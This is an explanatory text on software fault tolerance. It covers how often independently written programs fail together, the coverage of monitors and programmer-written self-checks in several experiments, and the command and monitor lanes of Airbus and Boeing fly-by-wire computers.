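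Poor programs failed almost independently, partly because of a mathematical limit. No difficulty θ can exceed 1, so E[θ²] can't exceed E[θ], and programs can fail together at most 1/E[θ] times as often as they would if they failed independently. That limit is 4 for programs that fail a quarter of the time and 10,000 for programs that fail once in 10,000. So near-independence among poor programs is no reason to expect it among good ones.

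For better programs the benefit stopped growing at about 100-fold. This means that program B also failed on about 1% of the inputs where A failed, not far from the 1.8% in the Knight and Leveson data. Across 61 problems and 89,402 programs, the pattern was similar:

| Failure rate of an average program | Benefit if failures were independent | Average benefit found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 | 68 |
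| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 135 |

Individual problems vary widely around the averages. One problem asks for the last non-zero digit of a factorial, such as 5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120, where the answer is 2. The most reliable of the faulty programs all failed on the same number, 9375, so adding a second program of that quality didn't help. Even the website's judge accepted both 3 and 8 as the answer. The right answer is 8, because the last non-zero digit of any factorial above 1 is even. A monitor that only checked whether the digit was even would have caught this failure, even though it couldn't have computed the answer.

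The study also tested one form of forced diversity, pairing programs written in different languages. Pascal programmers made far fewer mistakes in writing loops than C and C++ programmers, so the choice of language affects which mistakes people make. Yet pairing a C program with a Pascal program improved on random pairing by only about 13%, and pairing C++ with Pascal by about 7%. A language can prevent slips in a loop, but it can't prevent a programmer from overlooking the order of the two numbers.

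Finally, different inputs became hard as the programs got better. The ordering mistake dominated the difficulty function at a failure rate of 5 in 100, mistakes in the loops at 5 in 1,000, and mistakes in the calculation at 5 in 10,000. Van der Meulen concludes that debugging may shape the difficulty function more than the original development. The evidence is limited because the programs range from tens to a few hundred lines, and because removing bad programs from a collection is not the same as testing and repairing them. The 100-fold figure is a useful rough guide for small programs, but it would be unwise to apply it to the software of a whole aircraft.

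### Faults in the specification

On inputs where the specification is wrong, every program that follows it fails, so the difficulty is 1. Suppose this happens on one input in 1,000 and the difficulty elsewhere is 0.0001. A typical program still fails about 11 times in 10,000, as in the earlier example, but two programs now fail together 10 times in 10,000. Comparing them would miss 91% of the failures, up from at most 9% before, and adding programs from more teams would not change this.

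Many experiments cannot detect failures caused by errors in the specification. Researchers usually check outputs against a reference program, and if the reference follows the same specification, it will be wrong in the same way. Measured difficulty functions may therefore leave out the inputs on which redundancy is least useful.

Gaps and ambiguities in requirements do less damage than plainly wrong requirements, because people fill them in differently. When the PODS researchers compared their programs, all the remaining faults came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. Five appeared in only one program, and two appeared in two. The ordering mistake on the Valladolid website likewise affected about a third of the programmers, so comparing programs would often have exposed it.

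Testing removes specification faults more slowly than other faults. Bishop reports that in one experiment with three versions of a reactor shutdown program, specification faults made up 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 left after acceptance testing. Coordinators can help by sending every correction to all the teams and following it up. In a later flight-control experiment where they did this, no specification faults remained after acceptance testing. Giving each team a different specification might also help, but the specifications may then conflict about what the program should do.

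### How the versions are chosen

The formulas depend on Eckhardt and Lee's assumption that each program is a random, independent draw from the population. This independence applies to how programs are chosen, not to how they fail, and real projects only approximate it. Littlewood and colleagues point out that teams can communicate indirectly. When one team finds a fault in the specification, managers send every team a correction, which all of them may misread in the same way. A shared set of test cases, which Knight and Leveson avoided, can have a similar effect. If the developments influence each other, the probability that two programs fail together may exceed θ(x)² even on a single input, adding to the effect of the variance term. Influence could also make joint failures less likely, if a coordinator steered one team away from another's mistakes.

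The result is also an average over all the pairs that might have been chosen. A particular pair can do much better or much worse, and two programs might fail on entirely different inputs even if every input is equally hard for the population. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to a coin, which two heads in a row don't show to be biased. An engineer who has already bought two programs needs to know how much their failures overlap. The model can't be used to calculate that, but it gives a reason not to assume independence when there are too few failures to measure the overlap directly.

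A difficulty function for students may not apply to professional engineers or AI coding agents. For example, the coding agents' circle mistake gave some inputs a difficulty of about 0.375, but a different set of models could have given a much higher or lower figure.

### When one of the two parts is a monitor

Many monitors don't produce an answer of their own but only judge whether the system's answer is acceptable, which is often a simpler job. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, note that engineers argue fiercely about N-version programming but accept such checkers as obviously good practice. This is partly because they believe that a checker, having a different job, will make different mistakes. Popov and Strigini applied Eckhardt and Lee's approach to this arrangement and found the same difficulty, which is that you can't work out how reliable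 the two parts are together just from how reliable each one is.

Let m(x) be the probability that the monitor would accept a wrong output on input x. If people develop the system and the monitor separately, then

P(undetected failure) = E[θ × m] = E[θ] × E[m] + Cov(θ, m)

This has the same form as Littlewood and Miller's formula, with the monitor's miss rate in place of the second program's difficulty. The following monitors all miss about 1% of wrong outputs, averaged over all inputs. Each checks the system from the worked example, which fails 10% of the time on the hardest 1% of inputs and 0.01% of the time on the rest.

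| Monitor | Misses on hard inputs | Misses on other inputs | Coverage | Undetected failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good everywhere | 1% | 1% | 99% | 11 |
| Weak where the system is weak | 50% | 0.5% | 54% | 500 |
| Strong where the system is weak | 0% | 1% | 99.9% | 1 |

A tester who planted wrong outputs evenly across normal inputs could not tell these monitors apart, even though one would let through 500 times as many failures as another in operation. The covariance would not matter if a monitor were so simple and complete that it never accepted a wrong output, but showing that a monitor is perfect is a separate problem.

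Coverage also depends on what the wrong outputs look like. Popov and Strigini use the example of a program that calculates the sine of an angle, with a monitor that raises an alarm if the result is above 1, which no sine can be. Suppose two such programs fail on the same angle, whose sine is 0.5. One gives 1.3 and sets off the alarm, while the other gives 0.2 and does not. The same monitor therefore has different coverage for the two programs. A coverage figure from one system may therefore be wrong for another, or for the next release of the same one.

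Repairs can reduce a monitor's coverage. If developers rely on the monitor's alarms to find faults, they will fix the faults it detects and leave the ones it misses. The system then fails less often, but the monitor catches a smaller share of the remaining failures. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off for separately written programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

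## How well do self-checks written by programmers work?

A self-check is code inside a program, often only a few lines, that tests whether the program's own state or results are right. For example, a payroll program might refuse to pay anyone a negative salary. Engineers call a self-check an acceptance test if it examines a finished result and decides whether to use it. (The same term also refers to the trial that a new program must pass before delivery, such as the 200 cases in the 1986 experiment.) Self-checks are often the easiest monitors to build. They take much less work to write than a second program, and they can examine values that never appear in the output. These advantages don't show whether self-checks catch the mistakes that programmers really make.

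### Recovery blocks

An acceptance test is more useful if the program has something else to try when a result fails. Brian Randell and colleagues at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne developed an arrangement for this in the 1970s, the recovery block. Simcox (1988), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, a report for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, gives the steps:

1. Save the current state of the system.
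2. Run the main version of the program.
3. Apply the acceptance test to its result.
4. If the result passes, use it and discard the saved state.
5. If it fails, restore the saved state, run the next version and test again.
6. If no versions are left, report a failure.

The versions run one after another, so they don't need separate computers, and they don't have to be equally good. For a radar that tracks aircraft, Simcox suggests starting with a Kalman filter, a statistical method that weighs each new measurement against a prediction. If its result fails the test, the system tries a simpler filter, then dead reckoning, which assumes the aircraft has kept its course and speed. The fallback could also be the previous release of the same program, in case the new one introduced a mistake.

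Restoring the saved state is difficult when several programs exchange data. If one program sends a wrong position to a second and then returns to an earlier state, the second must go back too, and so must any program that has used the second one's results. In the worst case the whole system returns to its starting point. Randell and Xu (2025) discuss this "domino effect" and the coordinated recovery methods it prompted in a retrospective on the Newcastle group's work.

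The fallback versions run only when the test rejects a result, so they can't help if a wrong result passes. Simcox therefore wants the test to be extremely reliable, and recommends making it short, simple and smaller than the versions it checks. But a short test usually shows only that a result is acceptable. It might reject an aircraft position outside the radar's range but accept one within range that is wrong by ten kilometres.

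*Software Fault Tolerance: An Evaluation* (Anderson, Barrett and colleagues, 1985) describes an experiment by the Newcastle group on a naval command and control system that professional programmers had built to normal commercial standards. The group added recovery blocks and other protective features, then ran the system in simulated operations. According to van der Meulen, the added features masked 74% of the failures. To mask a failure, the system must detect it and a fallback must produce a usable result. The 74% covers all the protective features together, so it doesn't show how good the acceptance tests were by themselves.

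### When right answers differ

Correct results can differ slightly, which is a problem for any monitor that compares two calculations but not for a recovery block. Computers store most fractions only approximately, so two correct programs that add the same numbers in a different order may give 0.3 and 0.30000000000000004. A monitor that required identical results would raise a false alarm.

The usual remedy is a tolerance, which treats two results as equal if they differ by less than a set amount. Van der Meulen had to choose that amount for the programming-contest problems in his thesis, because their specifications generally gave no limit. If the tolerance is too small, the monitor raises false alarms, and if it is too large, the monitor accepts real mistakes. In 1994 Les Hatton and Andy Roberts reported a four-year comparison of nine commercial packages that process seismic data. Given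 the same data and settings, the packages could disagree in the first or second decimal place. Van der Meulen says that Hatton and Roberts traced these differences entirely to software errors rather than accumulated rounding.

Allowing a tolerance on the final answer doesn't help if a program has already made a decision based on a rounded number. Suppose a valve should open at 100 degrees. Because of rounding, one program calculates 99.9999999 and keeps the valve shut, while another calculates 100.0000001 and opens it. Susan Brilliant, working with Knight and Leveson, named this the consistent comparison problem. The programs could compare their temperatures before deciding, but then every program would have to calculate a temperature at that point, which limits how much their designs can differ.

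Some problems have several right answers. Two route planners may find different routes of the same length, and comparing their outputs would wrongly signal an error. An acceptance test can check each route on its own by confirming that the roads connect and adding up the distances.

### Seven kinds of check

Leveson, Cha and colleagues (1990), in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, list seven kinds of check, which come from a textbook by Anderson and Lee:

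- Replication checks do the calculation again, perhaps by another method, and compare the results.
- Timing checks test whether a task finishes within its time limit.
- Reversal checks work back from the output to the input, for instance by squaring a square root.
- Coding checks use extra information stored with the data, such as the last digit of a bank card number, which depends on the other digits.
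- Reasonableness checks test whether a value is plausible. A person's age should not be 200.
- Structural checks test whether stored data still fits together, for instance whether a list contains as many entries as its counter shows.
- Diagnostic checks run a component on inputs with known answers.

Self-checks differ in how much they can detect. A reversal check may catch every wrong answer, and for some problems this is mathematically guaranteed. A reasonableness check on someone's age would miss a mistake that turned 34 into 43. Replication checks are N-version programming on a small scale and, like it, can fail when both calculations contain the same mistake.

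### The 1990 experiment

Leveson and Knight ran the study with Stephen Cha and Timothy Shimeall. They took eight of the 27 programs that students had written for the 1986 launch experiment and hired 24 graduate students from the same two universities to write checks for them, three for each program. Each participant worked independently, first writing checks from the specification alone, then reading the program's code and adding more. The researchers ran the modified programs to see what the checks would detect.

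The participants wrote more than 800 checks, of which 34 were effective, meaning that they detected an error caused by a real fault. The eight programs contained only 20 known faults, so most of the checks must have guarded code that had nothing wrong with it. Those checks weren't necessarily bad, since they had no errors to detect.

A fairer measure is how many of the 20 known faults the participants found, which was 12. They found six of these by reading the code, as reviewers would, and on a real project they could have corrected those faults without writing checks. The checks therefore exposed only six of the 20 faults, even with three people working on each program. Most projects would have one person writing checks, and the participants varied greatly in how good they were at it.

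Some checks tested the right thing in the wrong place and so missed an error they could have caught. Others raised false alarms. In a recovery block, a false alarm makes the system discard a correct result and run a version that is probably worse. People who write checks make mistakes at about the same rate as other programmers, and some of the added code contained new faults, so adding checks could make a program less reliable.

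On the other hand, the participants found six previously unknown faults that the million inputs of the 1986 experiment had not revealed.

### A whole program as a check

One participant went much further than the others and rewrote the entire program with a different algorithm as a replication check. Each time the original program produced a result, the check compared it with the new program's result.

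The check caught 13 of the original program's 80 failures, a coverage of 16%. On the other 67, the two programs were wrong in the same way, so their results matched and the check accepted them.

This is much worse than the average of at least 98% for pairs of programs in the 1986 experiment. The participant had also deliberately chosen a different algorithm, which the 1986 programmers were not instructed to do. A different algorithm protects against mistakes in the first one, but not against a misunderstanding of what the program should calculate, because the programmer can build the same misunderstanding into both. One pair of programs is too little evidence for a general figure, but it does show that the 1986 average can be badly wrong for a particular pair.

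### Checks and votes find different faults

The researchers also compared self-checks with voting among the versions, using 100,000 new inputs. Voting alone found eight faults, self-checks alone found eight others, and both methods found a further ten, so each method found 18 of the 26. The total for self-checks equals the 12 known faults plus six new ones, so it appears to include faults that participants found by reading the code, which would overstate how well the checks work as monitors.

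The two methods found different faults mainly because they examine different things. A vote compares final results, so it can only detect a failure. A self-check can examine the program's internal state and detect an error that has not yet caused a failure and may never cause one. In the launch problem, a program might calculate an angle wrongly and still reach the right decision, because the wrong angle falls on the same side of the limit as the right one. A check on the angle would detect this error, which a vote on the decision would miss. This is probably how self-checks found six faults that a million inputs had not revealed.

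A voter could also compare internal values, but only if every version calculated the same values in the same order. Leveson and colleagues point out that there would then be no reason to write several versions. Self-checks don't have this limitation, because each one belongs to a single program and can use any of that program's variables.

A different advantage of voting is that nobody has to guess where the faults are. A self-check detects only errors its author anticipated, or others that happen to resemble them. A second version of the program can reveal a mistake nobody anticipated, as long as it doesn't contain the same mistake.

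In his doctoral thesis, *An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, Shimeall applied five techniques to separately written versions of one program: voting, run-time assertions (self-checks that state a condition that must hold), testing, structured code reading, and automatic analysis of how data moves through the code. Usually only one of the five techniques caught a given fault. He also found that voting among untested versions might improve reliability too little for important uses, and concluded that it was no substitute for testing.

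### Should the person writing the checks read the code?

The participants wrote only four of the 34 effective checks from the specification alone, and the other 30 after they had seen the code. This is some evidence against the view, also found in the IEEE standard, that checkers should stay separate from the work they check. The reason for that view is that a person who has spent hours following someone else's reasoning may come to share its mistakes.

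A person who has read the code knows which variables exist, where the calculation could easily go wrong and which cases the author may have forgotten. Someone who has seen only the specification can check inputs and outputs, but cannot check an intermediate value, such as an angle, without knowing that the program calculates it. When the final answer is yes or no, almost everything worth checking is an intermediate value.

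The comparison between four and 30 is not clean, because the same people wrote both sets of checks, always in the same order. By the time they saw the code, they had more practice and understood the problem better. A fairer test would have given the code to half of them from the start. Still, the gap is large, and it makes sense if the purpose is to detect failures rather than to be independent, because reading the code is one way to find the system's weak points, where a monitor most needs to work well.

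Reading the code helps most with mistakes that a careful reader can see, such as a wrong index or a missing case. It is more dangerous when the code contains a plausible misunderstanding, because the reader may find it convincing. The order used in the experiment is a reasonable compromise, because participants had to write checks from their own reading of the specification before the code could influence them, and they kept those checks when they added the rest.

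### Checks on thousands of programs

With eight programs, one unusual fault may determine whether a check succeeds or fails. Van der Meulen, Strigini and Revilla (2005), in *On the effectiveness of run-time checks*, instead tested simple checks on thousands of programs from the Valladolid programming website. They argue that knowing a check's coverage of one program is not very useful, because anyone who had tested the program enough to measure that coverage would also have found the faults and could remove them. A designer needs to know how well the check catches the mistakes that programmers tend to make.

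One of the three problems was the halving-and-tripling sequence, in which a program must find the longest sequence that starts between two given numbers. There were two types of check. A plausibility check looks at a single answer. For example, no step can do more than halve a number, so a sequence that starts from 32 must contain at least six numbers, and a program that reports fewer is wrong. A self-consistency check runs the program again on a related input. The result for 1 to 50 should equal the result for 50 to 1, and also the longer of the results for 1 to 25 and 25 to 50.

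The checks caught many failures of very bad programs. For better programs, the plausibility checks reduced undetected failures by a factor of only about 1.2 over most of the range. The check on the minimum length did best. It reduced undetected failures by a factor of 3.2 for groups of programs that failed on about one in 10,000 inputs, because many of the remaining faulty programs failed when the two numbers were equal. None of the self-consistency checks could detect that fault, but they caught others that the plausibility checks missed, so the two types worked better together.

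The second problem is to determine whether one number divides the factorial of another. The answer must be yes if the first number is no larger than the second, and a check based on this rule gave a factor between 1 and 1.6. The third problem is to calculate the percentage of prime numbers in a range. Checking that the answer was not below zero had almost no effect, but splitting the range in two and combining the results worked much better. Across all three problems, for groups of programs that failed between once in 100 and once in 10,000 inputs, every check had an average factor below 2, which corresponds to coverage below 50%.

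The researchers could not think of a useful check for many other problems on the website. If a program answers only yes or no, a plausibility check can often confirm only that the answer is one of those two.

### Are the checks themselves correct?

In the 2005 study the researchers wrote the checks themselves, presumably well. In *Experiences with the Design of a Run-Time Check*, Van der Meulen and Revilla (2006) had strangers write the checks too. They chose a problem in which a program must add as few letters as possible to a word to make it a palindrome, which reads the same in both directions. Given "aab", for instance, the program should add one letter to produce "baab". They then posted a second problem on the website, which was to write a program that checks such answers. The checker had to test seven properties, including whether the new word is a palindrome, contains the letters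 of the old one in order and has the right length.

Programmers in the study made mistakes more often in checkers than in first attempts at the palindrome program, even though a checker may seem simple to write. Of the 118 checkers, 64 were faulty (54%), compared with 67 of the 196 first attempts at the program (34%). The other 54 checkers were correct only if one overlooks a slip in the wording of one property, which most programmers had silently corrected in the same way. The checking problem may have been harder in one respect, since a checker has to handle any nonsense a broken program might produce.

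The most common fault in the checkers was failing on text that contained control characters, which are invisible codes that should never appear in a word. Some faulty palindrome programs read past the end of their stored data and output these characters. These programs and checkers therefore failed on the same occasions, even though the programmers who wrote them had different jobs and no contact. Van der Meulen and Revilla note that this may undermine the assumption that a program and its checker fail independently.

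Despite this, the average checker did nearly as well as a perfect one, except with the most reliable programs. Most of the checkers' faults seldom mattered. The researchers had also removed any checker that raised false alarms on more than 10% of inputs for any program, reasoning that a developer would soon notice such a fault. Only one of the remaining checkers raised any false alarms, so the study provides little evidence of how often ordinary programmers write checks that reject good results.

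More seriously, even a checker that applied all seven tests correctly would miss the most common fault in the palindrome programs, which was adding too many letters. For "aab", one added letter is enough, but a program might add two and give "baaab". This is a palindrome, contains the original letters in order and has the right length for two additions, so it passes all seven tests. Five programs shared one such fault and failed on 54% of inputs, and the checks never detected it. To catch it, a checker would have to work out the smallest number of letters that must be added, which is most of the original problem.

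The following table restates the results as coverage. For example, a check that halves the number of undetected failures has 50% coverage.

| Monitor | Undetected failures fall by a factor of | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility checks on the number sequence, most of the range | about 1.2 | about 17% |
| Best plausibility check on the number sequence, at its peak | 3.2 | 69% |
| Check on the factorial problem | 1 to 1.6 | 0 to 38% |
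| Most individual checks on palindromes | 1 to 3 | 0 to 67% |
| Second program for palindromes | 25 to 100 | 96 to 99% |
| Second program for the number sequence | about 100 | about 99% |

A second program worked far better than any of the checks, but it costs far more. The minimum-length rule takes one line of code, and a project could add dozens of such rules for the price of a second program. The programs were also small, with few internal values to examine, and the checks looked only at inputs and outputs, like those that the 1990 participants wrote from the specification alone. Those were the least successful checks in the 1990 study.

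Programmers often remove their checks at the end of development, when they believe the program is correct. The 2005 paper gives this habit some support, since it concludes that checks help unreliable programs most. Van der Meulen's thesis concludes instead that checks are as effective for reliable programs as for unreliable ones and do negligible harm. The measurements are too irregular to show which conclusion is right. In the palindrome study, the check on the word's length was very effective for some of the most reliable faulty programs, which nobody had predicted. Unless a check is slow or raises false alarms, there is little reason to remove it, because developers know least about the faults that survive testing.

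## How does a flight control computer check itself?

Airliner makers pay for a second program to check the first. On the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, each flight control computer consists of two smaller computers that check each other. If all the flight control computers of one type fail, a second type keeps the aircraft under control.

In the A320, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers instead of pulling on rods and cables, a design called fly-by-wire. The computers calculate how far to move each control surface, such as the elevators on the tail that raise and lower the nose, and hydraulic actuators move it. When the pilot pulls the stick back, the computers interpret this as a command for a certain vertical acceleration and find the elevator position that produces it, but keep within safe limits.

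A flight control computer can fail dangerously in two ways. It can send a wrong order, such as one that moves an elevator to its limit, or it can stop sending orders. Engineers call protection against wrong orders "safety" and protection against the loss of orders "availability". The computers on the older A310 controlled only the slats, flaps and spoilers, so they could disconnect whenever they might be faulty. The crew then had more work but could still fly the aircraft. Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001) say in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* that the A320's system had to be available under all circumstances. All three worked for Aerospatiale, the French company that developed the system.

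### Inside one computer

One half of each computer is the command lane and the other is the monitor lane (COM and MON in Airbus papers). A metal partition separates them. Each lane has its own processor, memory, input and output circuits, power supply and software.

The command lane calculates where a surface should be and drives the actuator. The monitor lane makes its own calculation and compares it with the surface's actual position. This comparison covers mechanical faults as well as calculation errors, because a jammed valve would also put the surface in the wrong place. Where necessary, each lane has its own position sensors. The elevators have extra sensors inside the hydraulic valves, which give an earlier warning.

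The lanes also continuously compare certain calculated values. If the difference exceeds a threshold for long enough, the lane that detects it opens relays that cut the computer's outputs. The monitor lane can also put the actuator on standby by switching off a valve on it. Each lane has a watchdog, a timer that raises an alarm if the program stops resetting it, as happens when the program gets stuck.

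With only two lanes, the computer can't determine which one is wrong, but it doesn't need to, because either lane can disconnect the whole computer. A fault in the monitor lane can therefore remove a working command lane, which is acceptable only because other computers are ready to take over.

These other computers are already running. Each computer continuously sends a signal that it is healthy, and when the signal stops, the next computer takes over almost instantly, with little or no jerk. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, a 2006 conference paper by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, gives the order for pitch control (nose up and down) on the A340-600. The first primary computer normally moves both elevators using the "green" hydraulic system. If it or one of its actuators fails, the second primary computer takes over with different actuators, powered by the "blue" system on the left and the "yellow"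 on the right. Two secondary computers come next. One of the four is enough to control the aircraft, and three would meet the safety targets. Airbus added the fourth so that the aircraft could take off with one already broken.

Concorde's autopilot computers had lane pairs before 1988. Traverse (2026), in *(Careful) Disruption for Safety*, lists this "proven architecture" among the reasons the A320 was a careful step as well as a disruptive one.

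### Choosing a threshold and a delay

Two healthy lanes rarely agree exactly. Their sensors differ slightly, mechanics can't adjust every part perfectly, and the lanes read their inputs at slightly different moments. Designers must decide how large a difference to allow, and for how long.

Take an invented elevator that can move at 40 degrees per second. Suppose that three kinds of harmless difference occur:

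- Sensors and mechanical adjustment cause a lasting difference of up to 0.5 degrees.
- One lane may read the stick 0.02 seconds after the other. During a fast movement this adds 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 degrees, for a total of 1.3 degrees, for up to 0.3 seconds.
- A single bad reading can cause a difference of any size for up to 0.05 seconds.

If the elevator runs away at full speed, the lanes differ by the threshold amount when the timer starts, and the elevator keeps moving until the timer runs out. Ignoring the time that the relays take,

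difference at disconnection = threshold + speed × delay

Suppose the aircraft can tolerate a lasting difference of 2 degrees and a brief one of 6 degrees. The table compares five possible settings.

| Threshold | Delay | Needless disconnections | Largest lasting difference allowed | Difference when a runaway stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6° | 0.1 s | During fast stick movements | 0.6° | 4.6° |
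| 0.6° | 0.4 s | None | 0.6° | 16.6° |
| 1.5° | None | After single bad readings | 1.5° | 1.5° |
| 1.5° | 0.1 s | None | 1.5° | 5.5° |
| 3° | 0.1 s | None | 3° | 7° |

Only the fourth setting avoids needless disconnections and keeps both differences within the limits. A long delay prevents false alarms just as well as a high threshold does, but it lets a runaway elevator move much too far.

Even with the best setting, the monitor would never detect a lasting difference of 1.4 degrees. Briere and colleagues deliberately accept such errors. The settings must be "wide" enough to prevent unwanted disconnections and "tight" enough for the aircraft to tolerate whatever the monitor misses. The designers therefore check how undetectable errors would affect the aircraft's handling and structural loads. Unlike most people who write self-checks, they know roughly how large an error has to be before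 it does harm, so they don't have to catch every one.

The delay creates its own blind spot. If the timer restarts whenever the lanes agree, a fault that comes and goes every 0.08 seconds would never trigger the fourth setting. Designers have to rule out such faults or show that the aircraft can cope with them.

Synchronizing the lanes more closely would allow a lower threshold. If they read the stick within 0.005 seconds of each other, the largest harmless difference during a fast movement would fall from 1.3 to 0.7 degrees. But the lanes would then need a common timing signal or more communication, which would add another way for both to fail together. Lanes that drift too far out of sync can also cause trouble, as happened on an A330 landing at Taipei in 2020, according to Aviation Safety Network.

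### Two layers of protection

The lane pair prevents a computer from sending wrong orders by disconnecting it. Each computer has its own lane pair, so identical computers might all disconnect for the same reason. Suppose the command program contains a mistake that appears only at a certain combination of speed and stick position. The monitor lane detects the wrong order, and the first computer disconnects. The second computer receives much the same inputs and runs the same programs, so it disconnects too.

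Airbus therefore uses two types of computer. The A320 has two ELACs (elevator and aileron computers) and three SECs (spoiler and elevator computers). Thomson-CSF made the ELACs with Motorola's 68010 processor, while SFENA and Aerospatiale made the SECs with Intel's 80186. Different teams developed the two types, which have different internal designs and functional specifications. Each type has one program for its command lane and another for its monitor lane. This makes four software packages, although Briere and colleagues write that "functionally, one would suffice".

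Because the command and monitor programs differ, both lanes are less likely to give the same wrong order. The difference between the ELAC and the SEC also makes it less likely that one mistake will shut down all five computers.

The SECs can't correct a wrong order that both lanes of an ELAC produce, because they take over only when the ELAC disconnects, and it won't disconnect if its lanes agree. For wrong orders, anything the two lanes of one computer share is therefore more dangerous than anything the ELAC and SEC share.

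The SEC also runs simpler control laws than the ELAC. The ELAC's laws use measurements of the aircraft's motion, while the SEC has only "direct" laws, in which a control surface moves in proportion to the stick's movement. A mistake in the requirements for the ELAC's laws needn't exist in the SEC's. The direct laws are close to the simpler alternative function that the four aviation authorities prefer.

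If both types of computer fail, A320 pilots have a last resort: they can still move the rudder and the horizontal stabiliser (the large tail surface to which the elevators are attached) with mechanical controls. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris (2004), in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, a set of slides that preceded their paper, describe the purpose of this mechanical backup as continued safe flight while the crew restores the computers. On later models, Airbus replaced it in stages with an electrical backup. The A350 has a separate control module, powered by its own hydraulically driven generator, that works if all the primary and secondary computers fail or lose their electrical supply.

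### What the two lanes still share

The two lanes of an Airbus flight control computer run different software on hardware of basically the same design (Traverse et al., 2006). The shared design probably goes back to the A320, because *Airbus Fly-By-Wire Computers* (Yeh, 2016) lists only one processor model for each type of computer on every Airbus from the A320 to the A380. A design mistake in that processor could make both lanes wrong at once. The different programs give some protection, because they may not trigger the mistake at the same moment or in the same way.

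The lanes also depend on the same measurements. Three units (ADIRUs) measure airspeed, altitude and motion for all the flight control computers. If two ADIRUs gave the same wrong speed, both lanes would calculate the same wrong order and agree. The main protection is to check the measurements before using them. The elaborate control laws accept a measurement only if at least two independent sources agree.

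When only one ADIRU is left, the computers check it against a sensor of a different kind. An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second with its nose rising steadily at 1 degree (0.0175 radians) per second must accelerate upwards at about 200 × 0.0175 = 3.5 metres per second squared. If the ADIRU shows that rate of rotation but a separate accelerometer doesn't measure that acceleration, one of them is wrong. This check is only partial, so the computers stop enforcing the safe limits and warn the pilots. If all three units fail, the computers switch to the direct laws, which don't need these measurements.

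Another shared source of error is the functional specification. Airbus engineers draw it in a graphical language in which every symbol has an exact meaning, and most of the A320's software specification was a direct copy of it. Copying prevents mistakes in translation, but it also carries any mistake in the original into the software. For the A340's primary computers, a tool turned the drawings into code automatically. The tool had two different translators, one for each lane, so a fault in one translator would make the lanes disagree, but a mistake in the drawing would pass through both.

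Airbus has used different methods to make the two programs differ. According to Yeh, the command program in the A330 and A340 was written in assembler, which is close to the processor's own instructions, and the monitor program was written in PL/M on the primary computers and Pascal on the secondary ones. On the A380, a tool generates the command program and people write the monitor program by hand. Using different languages alone helped little in van der Meulen and Revilla's data, but using different tools probably matters more here, because a fault in a shared compiler or code generator could affect both lanes.

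The two lanes also sit side by side, only to make maintenance easier, so heat, lightning or a fire could affect both. This is less dangerous than a shared specification, because a burnt computer is likely to stop sending orders rather than produce the same wrong order in both lanes, and another computer can then take over. Airbus puts the computers in three places and runs some of the wires under the floor, some overhead and some through the cargo hold. It also keeps the monitoring wires apart from the control wires.

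On the A380 and A350, Airbus planned to split each primary computer into two boxes, one per lane. Traverse and colleagues give an economic reason, which is that better self-tests would let airlines keep fewer spares.

### When the monitor is already dead

If the monitor lane calculates a wrong position, the lanes disagree and the fault is obvious at once. A fault that stops the monitor lane from disconnecting the computer is harder to find. If a relay has stuck closed, for example, the computer works normally until the command lane fails and the monitor lane can't disconnect it.

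The risk depends on how long such a fault can stay hidden. Suppose that a monitor loses its ability to disconnect once in 100,000 hours on average, and that a test finds the fault every 10 hours. The fault will on average have existed for half of the interval when the test finds it, so at a random moment

P(monitor is dead) ≈ (1/100,000) × (10/2) = 1/20,000

If nobody tested the monitor for 10,000 hours, the probability would be about 1 in 20. A command lane failure would then be about 1,000 times as likely to get past the monitor, even though neither lane had become less reliable.

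Airbus computers test themselves and the equipment connected to them when the aircraft's electrical power comes on, which happens at least once a day. Airbus also keeps standby computers running so that dormant faults show up before those computers are needed. A self-test can find only the faults it checks for. If it commands the relay to open but never checks that the output has stopped, the stuck relay will pass the test every day.

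Airbus generally prefers monitoring during normal operation to tests during scheduled maintenance because it leaves fewer hidden faults when an aircraft departs, but it also produces more warnings. Traverse and colleagues admit that some monitors have been too "talkative", which burdens airlines, and that getting all of them right before a new aircraft enters service has been difficult.

### From chance to agreement

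At first, Airbus relied on separate teams to make its computers differ from each other. The ELAC and SEC teams chose their own components, and because there were many suppliers, they usually chose different ones. Traverse and colleagues call this "random" dissimilarity.

Relying on two separate teams to choose different parts became less reliable as the number of electronics suppliers fell. Suppose each computer needs 20 kinds of component and both teams choose suppliers at random. With ten suppliers for each component, the teams will pick the same supplier for about two of the 20, but with only two suppliers, this rises to about ten. Real choices aren't random, and two good teams may prefer the same part because it is the best one.

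Airbus therefore had the teams decide together which components each would use, giving up some of their separation to make their products more different. This is sensible for components, because a parts list shows exactly where two computers overlap. It would be harder for mistakes in reasoning, which can't be listed in the same way. Airbus had at least one practical reason to value the difference, since an A320 once lost both ELACs in a single flight and the SECs kept it under control.

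The two types of computer still differ on the A380. According to Traverse and colleagues, the primary computers use PowerPC processors and the secondary computers use Sharc processors. Their automatic coding tools are also different.

Dissimilarity is expensive, but Airbus has not compensated by spending less on the quality of each program. Briere and colleagues state as a basic rule that "the software is made in the best possible way" and treat the differences between programs as an extra precaution. Hatton and Sha disagreed about whether to build several ordinary versions or one excellent version. Airbus avoids that choice by paying for several versions and trying to make each of them excellent.

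### The Boeing 777

Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777, entered service in 1995 with a different arrangement. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) describes its three primary flight computers, each with three lanes. All nine lanes calculate the same control laws at the same time. In each computer, one "master" lane sends out the results, and the three lanes compare their outputs. If one lane gives a wrong result, the other two exclude it and the computer keeps working. An Airbus computer has to disconnect when its lanes disagree, because two lanes can't form a majority.

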